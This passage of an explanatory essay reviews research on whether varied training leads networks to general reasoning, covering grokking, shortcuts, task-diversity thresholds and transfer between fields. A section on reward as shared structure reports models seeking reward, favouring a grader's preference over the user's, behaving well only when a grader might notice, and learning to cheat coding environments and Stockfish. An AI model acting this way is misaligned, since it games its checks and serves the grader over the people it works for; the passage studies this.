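Suppose a network has two weights and its extra error is w₁² + w₂². The settings with extra error of at most ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the error depends only on w₁, they form a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is one half. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold but the strip's only tenfold. A solution that leaves more weights free to vary has a lower λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out that λ also avoids one problem with volume, because it stays the same under a smooth change of the coordinates used for the weights.

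In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) linked λ to description length. They proved that, under certain conditions, a two-part code can describe *n* examples with an overhead that grows as λ log *n*. In Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion weights, networks with higher estimates of λ were harder to compress.

The theory makes its clearest prediction for an ideal Bayesian learner, which updates the probability of every solution as data arrive. To a good approximation, this learner favours the solution with the smallest value of

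*n*L + λ log *n*,

where L is the average error per example. Suppose a complex solution has a λ that is higher by 100 and an error that is lower by 0.1. With little data, the simple solution wins. The complex one takes over when *n* / log *n* reaches 100 / 0.1 = 1,000, which happens at about 9,100 examples (with natural logarithms). If the two solutions have exactly the same error, the simpler one wins however much data there is. That second case is the one step 3 needs, with a general process as the simpler solution and a bundle of heuristics as the other.

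In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning and then checked whether ordinary training resembles the ideal learner. They trained a network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In their main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. They measured error by regret, the gap between the agent's expected score and the best possible one.

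Regret fell in steps. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the corner but passed through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Each drop in regret came with a jump in complexity, and over 25 runs the average estimates of λ in the three phases were about 28, 126 and 329. In the second half of the last phase, λ gradually fell while the mouse's behaviour barely changed, which suggests that training was finding simpler ways to do the same thing.

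So training did resemble the ideal learner in this small world, although Elliott and colleagues say the exact relationship between the two is still an open problem. The result helps the argument less than it might appear to, because "go to the cheese", the most general of the three policies, was also the most complex. The preference for simplicity delayed this policy, and the network learned it only because the simpler policies did badly in enough episodes.

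The paper also considers an agent trained in many environments. A habit that is useful in most of them, such as acquiring resources, might be simpler to represent than a separate policy for each environment. Training could then favour the shared habit even if the separate policies scored higher. This is speculative, but it follows from the same trade-off.

### Grokking and the cost of memorising

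In 2021, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI discovered that a network can memorise its training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly learn to answer those too. This effect, which they called grokking, is useful for testing step 3 because the general solution replaces one that already makes almost no training errors.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studies this question mostly on modular addition, which here means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 and 50 give 37. A network can either memorise the pairs it trains on or learn a procedure that works for all 12,769 pairs.

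This explanation depends on weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still reduce its error by becoming more confident, but this usually requires larger weights, which increase the penalty. Training therefore tends to favour the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces more confidence from smaller weights. In grokking, the network learns the memorising circuit first because that is quicker. The general circuit develops slowly but is more efficient, so training gradually strengthens it and weakens the other.

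Memorising requires larger weights with each new example, while the general circuit already handles the new example and doesn't have to change. There should therefore be a critical dataset size above which the general circuit needs smaller weights than memorising does. This resembles the break-even point for description length, with examples in place of domains and weight size in place of bits.

To check how efficient each solution was, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on so much data that they relied almost entirely on the general circuit. As predicted, more data made the memorising networks less efficient and had no effect on the efficiency of the general ones. They then took networks that had grokked and trained them further on small subsets of the same examples. When the subset was below the critical size, the networks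 went back to memorising, and their accuracy on other pairs fell to almost zero. The strength of weight decay did not affect the size at which this happened, which was also as predicted. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 networks ended up with a mixture of the two solutions, and one levelled off at 83% accuracy.

These networks had already learned the general solution, and they lost it without seeing any new examples. Later training on narrow data could likewise erode a general process learned from varied data, at least if a narrow solution is more efficient on that narrow data.

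In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea with invented facts. They trained a network on single facts, such as who someone's spouse is and where that spouse was born, and on some of the conclusions that follow from combining two of them. The network eventually learned to draw new conclusions, and how soon it did so depended on the ratio of conclusions to single facts, not on the total amount of data. That makes sense if memorising takes more storage with every conclusion, while a general circuit has to store only the single facts.

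The main weakness of the explanation is that grokking also happens without weight decay, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect that gradient descent has a similar built-in preference. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that networks without weight decay often stop learning because their confidence grows until rounding errors reduce the gradient to zero. When they changed the output calculation to prevent this, the networks grokked without any penalty on large weights. Weight decay may still speed up grokking.

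Modular addition also has only two main kinds of solution, whereas language has many, ranging from whole memorised sentences to rules of grammar. Varma and colleagues expect these to differ widely in efficiency and speed of learning. A model trained on text may therefore improve by replacing one solution with another in many small steps, with no single moment when a general process takes over.

### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

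*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes networks trained on images of a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. The trained networks relied entirely on the digits. Replacing the digits at random reduced accuracy to chance, while replacing the vehicles did not reduce it. Researchers call such solutions shortcuts, because they work in training but fail when the accidental pattern disappears.

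A shortcut can also stop a network from learning anything better. In a standard two-way classifier, each example pushes the network's output in proportion to 1 minus the probability the network assigns to the right answer. An untrained network gives the right answer a probability of about 0.5. If a shortcut raises this to 0.99, the push falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so the signal for learning any other rule is 50 times weaker. Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues analysed this effect, known as gradient starvation, in 2021.

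In grokking, a better solution replaces memorisation even after the error has almost vanished, because memorising requires larger weights with every added example. The same process doesn't remove a shortcut such as "look at the digit", which needs no larger weights for a million images than for a thousand. More data of the same kind will therefore never make the shortcut inefficient, and only examples that break it will. Similarly, if the cheese is always in the corner during training, the mouse learns to go to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

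A bundle of heuristics falls between these two cases. It doesn't grow much with extra examples of a problem it already covers, but it does grow when new kinds of problem need new rules. The pressure towards a general process should therefore depend much more on the number and variety of tasks than on the amount of data.

It is also unclear whether gradient descent finds tidy solutions at all. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, with networks trained by gradient descent to reproduce the same images. In the evolved network for a skull, changing a single weight might open the mouth or close an eye. Similar changes to the trained network distorted several parts of the image at once. Kumar and colleagues call the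 trained networks' representations fractured and entangled, and suggest that large models may have the same problem.

This is a serious warning against inferring a network's internal order from its output. It is a weaker objection to the argument from diverse training, because each network had to draw only one picture and so had no incentive to form a reusable idea of a mouth or an eye. A fairer test would be to have one network draw thousands of faces, and then look for parts that it uses in all of them.

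### Search is short but slow

A network may have billions of weights for storage, but it has to answer within a fixed amount of computation, so time can be scarcer than space. The researcher Ivan Vendrov has used this to challenge the argument that compression favours search. A search procedure may be short to write down, but it takes time to run because it has to consider many possible actions and evaluate their consequences. If a network has plenty of storage and little time, training should favour stored responses that are quick to use.

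Chess offers some support. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict how Stockfish, a chess program that looks many moves ahead, would rate each move. The network reached a rating of 2895 in online blitz games against people, with no search program attached. It could reuse the results of searches Stockfish had already done, although it may also have learned to look ahead somewhat itself.

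John Wentworth replied to Vendrov that listing and evaluating actions is only the crudest form of search. His definition covers any general planning method, including efficient ones that relax constraints or reuse answers to subproblems. People working on a hard problem spend most of their time on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and consider few complete solutions.

Vendrov accepted this description of people but thought it showed that their reasoning is not very search-like. He gave the example of Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving sets of linear equations, which calculates the answer without trying any candidates. He found it strange that this might count as search under Wentworth's definition.

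The disagreement is partly about what "search" means. The argument about shared structure needs only a general way of solving problems, so Wentworth's broad meaning is the relevant one, and the amount of computation brute force requires is not an objection to the argument. But the efficient methods he describes still take many steps in sequence. Relaxation alone may require solving several easier problems before the original one.

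A transformer needs a separate copy of a subroutine in every layer that uses it. An ordinary computer program stores the body of a loop once, but a transformer needs 50 copies for a loop of 50 steps, so it loses most of the saving in description length that comes from reusing the subroutine. Gradient descent can't simply copy a useful circuit from one layer to another, because it adjusts each weight according to that weight's effect on the error.

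Wang, Yue and colleagues trained networks on invented facts. The networks looked up the first fact in their lower layers and the second in their upper layers. If a fact had never served as the second step in training, the upper layers had no copy of it, and the network failed to use it as the second step. Performance improved when the researchers made different layers share their weights. Recurrent networks feed their output back through the same weights, so they don't need a separate copy of each fact for each step.

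Written-out reasoning gives an ordinary transformer much of the same advantage, since every intermediate result passes through the same layers again. Llama 3.1 405B can carry out up to 500 sequential steps per token, so it could carry out up to 5 million over 10,000 tokens. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2024 that if the number of written steps can grow as any fixed power of the problem's length, certain idealised transformers can solve exactly the problems that conventional computers can solve in a similarly limited time.

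Such a proof doesn't show that training will find the right procedure, and each written token carries little information, at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. Still, written reasoning lets general methods take up much less of a model's capacity, because a model that has learned to try a small case first can store that method once and use it anywhere in a proof or a contract dispute. Written reasoning also helps a bundle of heuristics, because a model that has memorised the usual opening steps for ten thousand kinds of exam question can reuse each of them and has room in a long answer to combine them.

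## How much variety in training it takes

If each new kind of task adds to a bundle of heuristics but leaves a general procedure unchanged, a network should stop learning tasks one by one once there are enough of them. Allan Raventós and colleagues found such a threshold in *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (2023). They used tasks simple enough that they could calculate exactly what a memorising network and a general one would each output.

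### A threshold in linear regression

Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. A small transformer was given up to 16 examples of the task, each with eight inputs and one output. The output was the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by the matching hidden number, plus some random noise. The transformer then had to predict the output for new inputs. Its weights stayed fixed during this, so it had to infer the task from the examples, which researchers call in-context learning. The number of tasks used in training ranged from 2 to about a million across runs.

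One way to do this is to keep a list of all the training tasks and average their predictions, giving more weight to the tasks that fit the examples better. Another is to estimate the hidden numbers from the examples alone, using a method called ridge regression. Suppose there is only one hidden number, and it was always 1 or 3 in training but is 5 in a new task. The list method will settle on 3, however many examples it gets, while ridge regression will get close to 5.

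With fewer than about 16,000 training tasks, longer training brought the networks closer to the list method, which does worse on new tasks. With more than about 33,000, longer training brought them closer to ridge regression, and they solved new tasks nearly as well as familiar ones. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold.

This seems odd at first, because the list method has the lowest possible expected error for any fixed set of training tasks. Gradient descent still didn't produce it with 33,000 tasks, though its advantage at that number is tiny. Storage alone doesn't obviously explain this, since the list would contain about 262,000 numbers and the network had about 1.6 million weights. But the network would also have needed some way to compare every entry with the examples.

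Yue Lu and colleagues (2024) analysed a simplified transformer mathematically and found a sharp change from memorising to generalising once there are more tasks than dimensions. By that rule, eight or nine tasks should have been enough. The simplified network probably generalises so early because it is too simple to carry out the list method. Alex Nguyen and Gautam Reddy (2024) instead attributed the change to how fast the circuits for memorising and generalising develop. In the small transformers they studied, the two circuits developed largely independently, and the one that developed faster determined what the network did.

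Speed also matters in Liam Carroll and colleagues' 2025 account, which uses singular learning theory. At intermediate numbers of tasks, their networks first behaved like ridge regression and later specialised in the training tasks, as the list method does. The theory predicts this order if ridge regression is simpler, because the list method is only slightly more accurate. In grokking, the order is reversed, with the general method learned after the special rules.

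Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found that they could predict such networks' answers almost perfectly, throughout training, with a weighted average of a memorising method and a general one. The weights depended on each method's accuracy and complexity. They also found that the time a network takes to switch from the general method to memorising grows faster than the number of tasks. A measured threshold might therefore be higher after longer training.

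All these experiments tested networks on new tasks from the same source as the training tasks. Chase Goddard and colleagues (2025) varied how widely the training tasks were spread as well as their number. When the hidden numbers all pointed in similar directions, networks learned a method that worked on new tasks within that region but failed outside it. When the spread was wide enough, the method worked for hidden numbers pointing in any direction. So training on a million varieties of contract dispute might produce a good general method for contract disputes that doesn't help in chemistry.

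### Games and simulated worlds

Earlier work on video games had found a roughly similar pattern. In 2019 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 games with levels generated by a program. Agents that trained on a few levels learned those levels and failed on others. They generally needed 500 to 1,000 levels to cope with new ones, and in some games they still did worse on new levels than on training levels until they had trained on about 10,000. However, a new level of the same game is more like a new example than a new task.

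DeepMind's XLand (2021) varied the tasks too. XLand is a three-dimensional world in which a program generates the landscape, the objects and the goals, such as standing near a purple cube or staying out of an opponent's sight. The agents trained on 3.4 million tasks. They earned some reward on nearly every test task that was possible for a person, and could take part in hide-and-seek and capture the flag without having trained on either. The researchers noticed that agents facing an unfamiliar goal often experimented, moving objects around until they reached a state that earned reward.

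Moving things around until something works, then stopping, is useful in many games, but it needs no model of the situation and no plan. It is a single broad heuristic, like keeping one hand on the wall of a maze. XLand is good evidence that varied training produces widely useful behaviour, but weaker evidence that the behaviour comes from reasoning.

In 2023, DeepMind trained an agent called AdA in a richer version of XLand. AdA got several attempts at each unfamiliar task and improved from one to the next within minutes, about as fast as people do, while its weights stayed fixed. Persistence alone doesn't explain this improvement, since the agent had to remember what it had found out and use it. The new version of XLand had about 10^40 possible tasks, and DeepMind compared agents trained on pools of 200 million and 25 billion of them. Training on the larger pool gave better results on new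 tasks, so more variety still helped beyond 200 million tasks, in a world where all tasks had the same physics and controls.

### Language models and the choice of tasks

Nobody can say how many tasks a trillion words of pretraining text contain, but researchers can more easily vary the training that comes afterwards. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google (2021) trained a language model of 137 billion weights to follow instructions, using groups of related tasks, and tested it on groups they had left out. The model scored higher on the left-out groups as they increased the number of training groups from one to seven. The same kind of training made models of 8 billion weights or fewer worse at the left-out tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up their capacity.

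In 2022, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google fine-tuned language models on up to 1,836 tasks and found that most of the gain came from the first 282. They suggested that the other tasks added little variety, or that fine-tuning mostly helped the model express knowledge it had gained in pretraining. If the second explanation is right, a few hundred tasks are enough to bring out general abilities, but we learn little from this result about how many it takes to create them.

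Much of the recent work uses reinforcement learning in environments, which here are programs that generate problems and check the answers. In *TRON*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 520 of them for models that reason about images. In one, the model sees a triangle with two angles labeled and has to find the third. At higher difficulty, the same program generates problems that take a chain of four deductions. The other environments include charts, folded cubes, sudoku and counting, and each can generate unlimited new problems.

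Training on the collection improved all three models that Yang and colleagues tried. Across ten outside sets of test questions, the average score rose from 52.6% to 55.2% for Qwen3-VL-4B, from 40.9% to 43.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 63.4% to 66.5% for MiMo-VL-7B. The gains are modest, but they appeared on mathematics, spatial puzzles and scientific charts, so the models had learned something beyond the programs they trained on. These figures compare each model before and after training, so they can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of extra training.

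Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) varied the number of environments in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, using a pool of 200 for agents that act on what they see in images. They kept total computation fixed as they added more types of environment. Performance fluctuated, and with some numbers of types it fell. To find out why, they rewrote a set of environments to present the same problems as text. They then compared models trained on one environment each with a single model trained on all of them.

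| Version of the same environments | Separate models, average score | One mixed model, average score | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.4 | 69.5 | −1.3% |
| Images | 48.4 | 43.2 | −10.7% |

The rules were identical in both versions, so the environments had the same shared structure in both. With images, adjustments that helped in one environment harmed another more often than with text. Shared structure is evidently not enough if the network has trouble extracting it from its inputs. Even with text, the mixed model only came close to matching the separate ones. One network could do the work of many, but on average it was no better at the tasks.

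Zhu and colleagues then selected environments by ability. They recorded agents' attempts and had a language model break these down into reusable steps, such as identifying the target's position, which yielded 72 core abilities. A selection program repeatedly added the environment that contributed the most new abilities, penalising those that resembled one already chosen or pulled the weights in an opposing direction. Thirty environments covered all 72 abilities, and training on them could beat training on the full 200. This fits the earlier calculation of description length, in which extra domains favour a shared procedure only if it applies to them.

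Solutions can vary as well as tasks. Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model on worked solutions, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, kept the number of solutions fixed and varied how many models had written them, and also how many puzzle environments they came from. After reinforcement learning on another set of puzzles, Qwen3-4B had 64 attempts at each new puzzle. The share of puzzles it solved at least once was about 18 percentage points higher with solutions from twelve models than with solutions from one. Increasing the number of environments from 16 to 399 raised that share by at most 6.4 points, and by less than half a point when twelve models had written the solutions.

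Solutions written by several models might help only because one of those models writes better solutions. Zhang and colleagues therefore also selected solutions from a common pool by their sequence of steps, choosing either very varied routes or very similar ones. When OLMo3-7B was trained on varied routes and given eight attempts per problem, it solved 16.9 percentage points more of the problems from environments absent from fine-tuning. It solved 1,133 problems that the version trained on similar routes missed, while the reverse was true of only 53, though these results come from single runs. In mathematics, varied routes gave an advantage of 3.4 to 6.2 points even when a single model had written all the solutions. However, reinforcement learning included the environments absent from fine-tuning, so the 16.9-point gain doesn't measure success on wholly unfamiliar tasks.

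The likely reason has to do with how this kind of reinforcement learning works. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training strengthens whatever distinguishes the successes from the failures. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare. With a chance *q* of success on each of *G* attempts, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − *q*^*G* − (1 − *q*)^*G*.

Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another has an even chance on every problem, so both average 50%. With eight attempts per problem, the first never gets a mixed result, where some attempts succeed and others fail, and so it learns nothing. The second gets a mixed result 99% of the time. Before reinforcement learning, the OLMo model with varied routes had mixed results on 35 of 64 mathematics problems, compared with 30 for the other model, despite slightly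 lower average accuracy. A difference of five problems is weak evidence for this explanation, but the mechanism is plausible, because a model that knows several ways to approach a problem is more likely to have one that sometimes works.

### Gradual or abrupt?

The sharpest changes appear in small networks trained on artificial tasks. In 2022 Louis Kirsch and colleagues made a huge number of tasks out of handwritten digit recognition by scrambling the images and labels differently for each task. After training on enough of these, a network could learn to classify other kinds of images, such as clothing, from a handful of examples. Near the number of tasks where this became possible, almost every training run produced a network that either clearly memorised or clearly generalised.

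In the regression experiments, the change was more gradual when networks were compared at the same point in training. Networks near the threshold gave answers between those of the two methods. Longer training sharpened the change by moving networks on either side of the threshold in opposite directions. "Abrupt" here describes a difference between networks trained on different numbers of tasks, not a sudden jump in one network's abilities.

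Larger systems haven't shown such a clear pattern. Google's language models improved steadily with more groups of tasks at first, then much less as further groups were added, while Zhu and colleagues found that performance rose and fell as variety increased. Several of the comparisons also used only two amounts of variety, as with AdA's two pools of tasks, so they can't show whether improvement is gradual or sudden.

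A large model may learn different methods abruptly at different levels of training variety. For example, it could learn a shared method for arithmetic after a few hundred kinds of problem, and one for planning only after a hundred thousand. Averaged over many such methods, its overall score would rise smoothly, for the same reason that the loss falls smoothly in the quantization model. The evidence so far supports abrupt changes where two well-defined methods compete on one kind of task, but gives little reason to expect a large model to become general all at once.

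### Variety favours whatever carries over

Reinforcement learning raises another question about variety, because it strengthens any way of thinking that tends to earn reward. *Physics of RL*, an essay from early 2026, uses a small mathematical model to describe this. Its main example is reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and then doing it. The alternative is a local approach, which earns the reward in one environment without reasoning about reward.

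Take a single environment first. Let *p* be the model's propensity, the share of its attempts that use reward-seeking. Let *r* be its skill, or average reward, on those attempts, and *l* its skill on the rest. Its average reward is then

*p r* + (1 − *p*) *l*.

To see what training does to the propensity, we can describe *p* by its log-odds, *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which can take any value. Following the slope of the average reward changes *z* at a rate proportional to

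*p* (1 − *p*) (*r* − *l*).

Reward-seeking therefore spreads if it gets more reward than the local approach, though slowly at first if it is rare. Both skills also improve with practice, and a skill's learnability is how much it improves over a given number of attempts.

Suppose reward-seeking earns 0.6 on average and the local approach 0.2, but only 1% of attempts use reward-seeking. The local approach then gets 99 times as much practice. If *l* reaches 0.6 before reward-seeking becomes common, and *r* hasn't improved, the difference in brackets is zero and the propensity stops rising. The model ends up with a local approach that works, even though reward-seeking was better at the start.

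With many environments, improvements can carry over from one to another. In the simplest version all *N* environments are equally similar, and a fraction *c* of each improvement transfers to every other environment. Learning then speeds up by a factor of

1 + (*N* − 1) *c*.

If *c* is 0.05 for reward-seeking and zero for local tricks, 101 environments make reward-seeking develop six times as fast and don't speed up the local tricks at all. The critical diversity is the number of environments at which reward-seeking becomes dominant. In the essay's simulations, it rose as the starting propensity for reward-seeking fell, and the relationship was nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales. Each tenfold drop in the starting propensity therefore multiplies the critical diversity by about the same amount. Enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant however rare it is at the start, provided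 that it has an initial advantage in skill and transfers at least as well as the local tricks.

These equations are not specific to reward. If *p* is the propensity to try a small case first, or to look for a constraint that can be relaxed, the same competition with local tricks determines whether that method spreads. The model is thus the most explicit account so far of how varied training could produce a general reasoning process. For this to happen, the method has to appear occasionally before training can strengthen it. It also has to be better than local tricks early on, or improve faster, and skill at it has to transfer.

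The essay acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic. For example, its model assumes that improving at a task through the local approach never helps a network when it uses reward-seeking. Dropping this assumption would make it easier for reward-seeking to win. The model also assumes that skills require no resources, and a commenter pointed out that this could bias it in the other direction. If reward-seeking only works on top of local skill, a network might do better to keep improving the local skill. The essay tested its equations only in simulations, and proposed measuring skill, learnability and transfer in language models as the next step.

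In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which presents a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework expresses the training pressures that make a trait more or less common as measurable quantities. They checked it on models of different sizes and in several reinforcement-learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, with the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

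When computation is fixed, adding environments leaves less practice for tricks that work in only one. If a model divides 10,000 attempts evenly among 10 environments, each such trick gets at most 1,000 attempts' worth of practice. With 1,000 environments, each gets at most 10, while a strategy that works everywhere can still benefit from all 10,000. This may also help explain the uneven results of Zhu and colleagues, because a network that hasn't found a strategy that transfers only gets less practice in each environment as more are added.

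### Reward as shared structure

Training environments have more in common than logic, causes and physics. Every reinforcement-learning environment also has a grader, whether the task is about chess or contract law, so working out what the grader rewards is useful in all of them. A procedure for doing that could save as many bits as a procedure for sound reasoning, so variety in training doesn't favor either one.

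Variety usually helps against shortcuts, because a new environment can break the accidental pattern that a shortcut relies on. But a new environment can't break reward-seeking this way if the model is capable enough and can tell what earns reward, because a reward-seeking model has a reason to avoid any behaviour that is penalised there.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because it need not look like cheating. Alex Meinke, one of the researchers behind Trait Selection Decomposition, distinguishes it from reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward by doing something its designers did not intend. A reward-seeking model might see that it could fake a program's test results, suspect that a grader would notice, and write the program properly instead. Reward hacking can also happen without reward-seeking. In a well-known racing-game experiment, a boat with no concept of reward collected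 points by going in circles.

An experiment on OpenAI's o3 found some evidence of reward-seeking in a large model. Højmark and colleagues described it on OpenAI's alignment blog in July 2026. They took versions of the model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and trained each on invented documents in which the grader's preference conflicted with someone else's. In one case, graders rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as the user, preferred ordinary loops. Versions from later in the run followed the grader's preference more often.

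This suggests that reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit, but the comparison is between stages of a single run and doesn't isolate the effect of variety. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including how they were trained, so Olmo 3 may have had too little training or variety for the effect to appear, or the effect may be specific to o3.

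Reward hacking learned in coding transfers only partly to other tasks. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a large and deliberately varied set of coding environments that they could cheat. Both learned to cheat reliably, and both also cheated in a separate test against the chess program Stockfish. Outside coding they showed some of the same tendency, but they sometimes missed shortcuts that the researchers thought were obvious and generally didn't try very hard to exploit the environment.

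## Transfer between fields and the pattern of test scores

If varied training produces a general reasoning process, practice in one field should improve a model's work in others. Researchers have tested this by training models only on mathematics or only on games, then giving them problems from other fields.

### Training on mathematics alone

Developers often tune language models on mathematics because a program can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other fields. But the models differed in size, data and training method, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion weights, on the same set of mathematics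 problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. Another learned to imitate correct step-by-step solutions written by a larger model.

| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
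| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical exam questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised scores on all eight tests outside mathematics, while imitation lowered scores on six, some severely. So the same problems can help or harm other abilities, depending on how the model learns from them.

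However, planning accounts for about two-thirds of the total rise on the four reasoning tests outside mathematics. The standard ACPBench questions are yes-or-no or multiple choice, so random guessing would score well above the original model's 10.7%. The original model probably often failed to answer in a form that the scoring program accepted, and both kinds of training fixed this. The average of the other three tests rises from 36.6 to 46.2 with reinforcement learning, but only to 37.5 with imitation.

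The remaining gain of nearly ten points is also uneven, at 15 points in science and 11 in programming but less than 3 on medical questions, which depend more on remembering facts. A hybrid should behave like this, improving in the steps that fields share while still needing each field's own knowledge.

Mathematics may be an unusually good field to start training in. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports on models each trained in one of four fields and tested in the other three. Their guaranteed minimum accuracy, which allows for luck in the choice of test problems, improved in nine of the twelve pairings. Training on mathematics helped in every other field, by as much as 25.9 points in general reasoning, whereas training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered the result in mathematics by 4 points. *Transferability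 for General Reasoning* (2026) also reports sharp differences between training fields. It proposes choosing the next field partly by whether the weight changes that help there would also help in the others.

### Games and logic puzzles

Some transfer between science and programming is unsurprising because both use mathematics. Games have much less in common with school subjects. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by having them play tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game against copies of themselves. A model received a reward only at the end of a game, and its opponent improved along with it. The researchers then gave the models eight tests, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. As a control, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

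| Model | Before | After imitating games | After playing games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on poker alone raised the first model's average to 43.4, so the other two games added little on these tests. Training against random players failed, and training against a fixed model gave smaller gains, apparently because the learner found that opponent's weaknesses and then stopped improving.

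Liu and colleagues looked for habits that could explain the transfer, using another language model to classify 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the models worked through cases one at a time in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. The cases might be folding and calling in poker, or the possible values of a whole number in an equation. Calculating expected values, which is central to poker but useful in fewer mathematics problems, appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These figures fit the idea that a method can spread from games to mathematics, but they don't show that the method caused the higher scores.

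Logic puzzles are closer to mathematics. The puzzles in *Logic-RL* (2025) concern an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one of them, Zoey says that Oliver isn't a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. Suppose Zoey is a knight. Then Oliver is a knave, and both halves of his statement are false, which makes the whole statement true. But knaves can't tell the truth, so Zoey must be the knave and Oliver the knight.

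After reinforcement learning on 5,000 such puzzles, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights more than doubled its score on AIME and improved by over a third on AMC, an easier contest. Making an assumption and looking for a contradiction is useful in both the puzzles and the contest problems. But the training also rewarded the model for setting out its answer in a fixed format. And AIME is hard for a model this size, so a few more correct answers are enough to double its score.

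### New abilities or old ones brought out?

These models were all pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, so the later training may have only brought out abilities they already had. It may also have taught simple habits that help on any test, such as writing out the steps, not stopping too early, and putting the final answer where the scoring program checks for it.

The results from games give some support to both possibilities. The three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points, while the two models that developers had already tuned gained at most 2. Room for improvement doesn't explain this, because Octothinker and Llama started less than 2 points apart.

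Training only on tic-tac-toe raised the model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash from 0.2% to 97.6% in Pig Dice, a game in which players decide after each roll whether to roll again. Luck plays such a large part in Pig Dice that even a poor player should win sometimes, so the original model was probably failing to make legal moves. Training on tic-tac-toe could have corrected that without teaching the model anything about dice.

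Continuing to write out reasoning seems to matter as well. Liu and colleagues compared each reward with the average for the player's role in that game, to allow for advantages such as moving first. Without this adjustment, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their average on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

The choice of training problems may matter surprisingly little. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion weights on ordinary chat prompts, using a reward model (a network that rates answers). On tests of mathematics and programming, this worked nearly as well as training on mathematics with checked answers. But gains on open-ended tasks required a reward model rather than checked answers, and they grew as the prompts became more open-ended. If a model can improve at mathematics by answering chat prompts, it must already have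 most of what it needs to solve those mathematics problems.

Huan and colleagues found something similar when they compared their models' internal activity before and after training. Reinforcement learning changed that activity much less than imitation did. The words that reinforcement learning affected most included "But" and "So", as one would expect if the model had mainly learned when to check a step or draw a conclusion.

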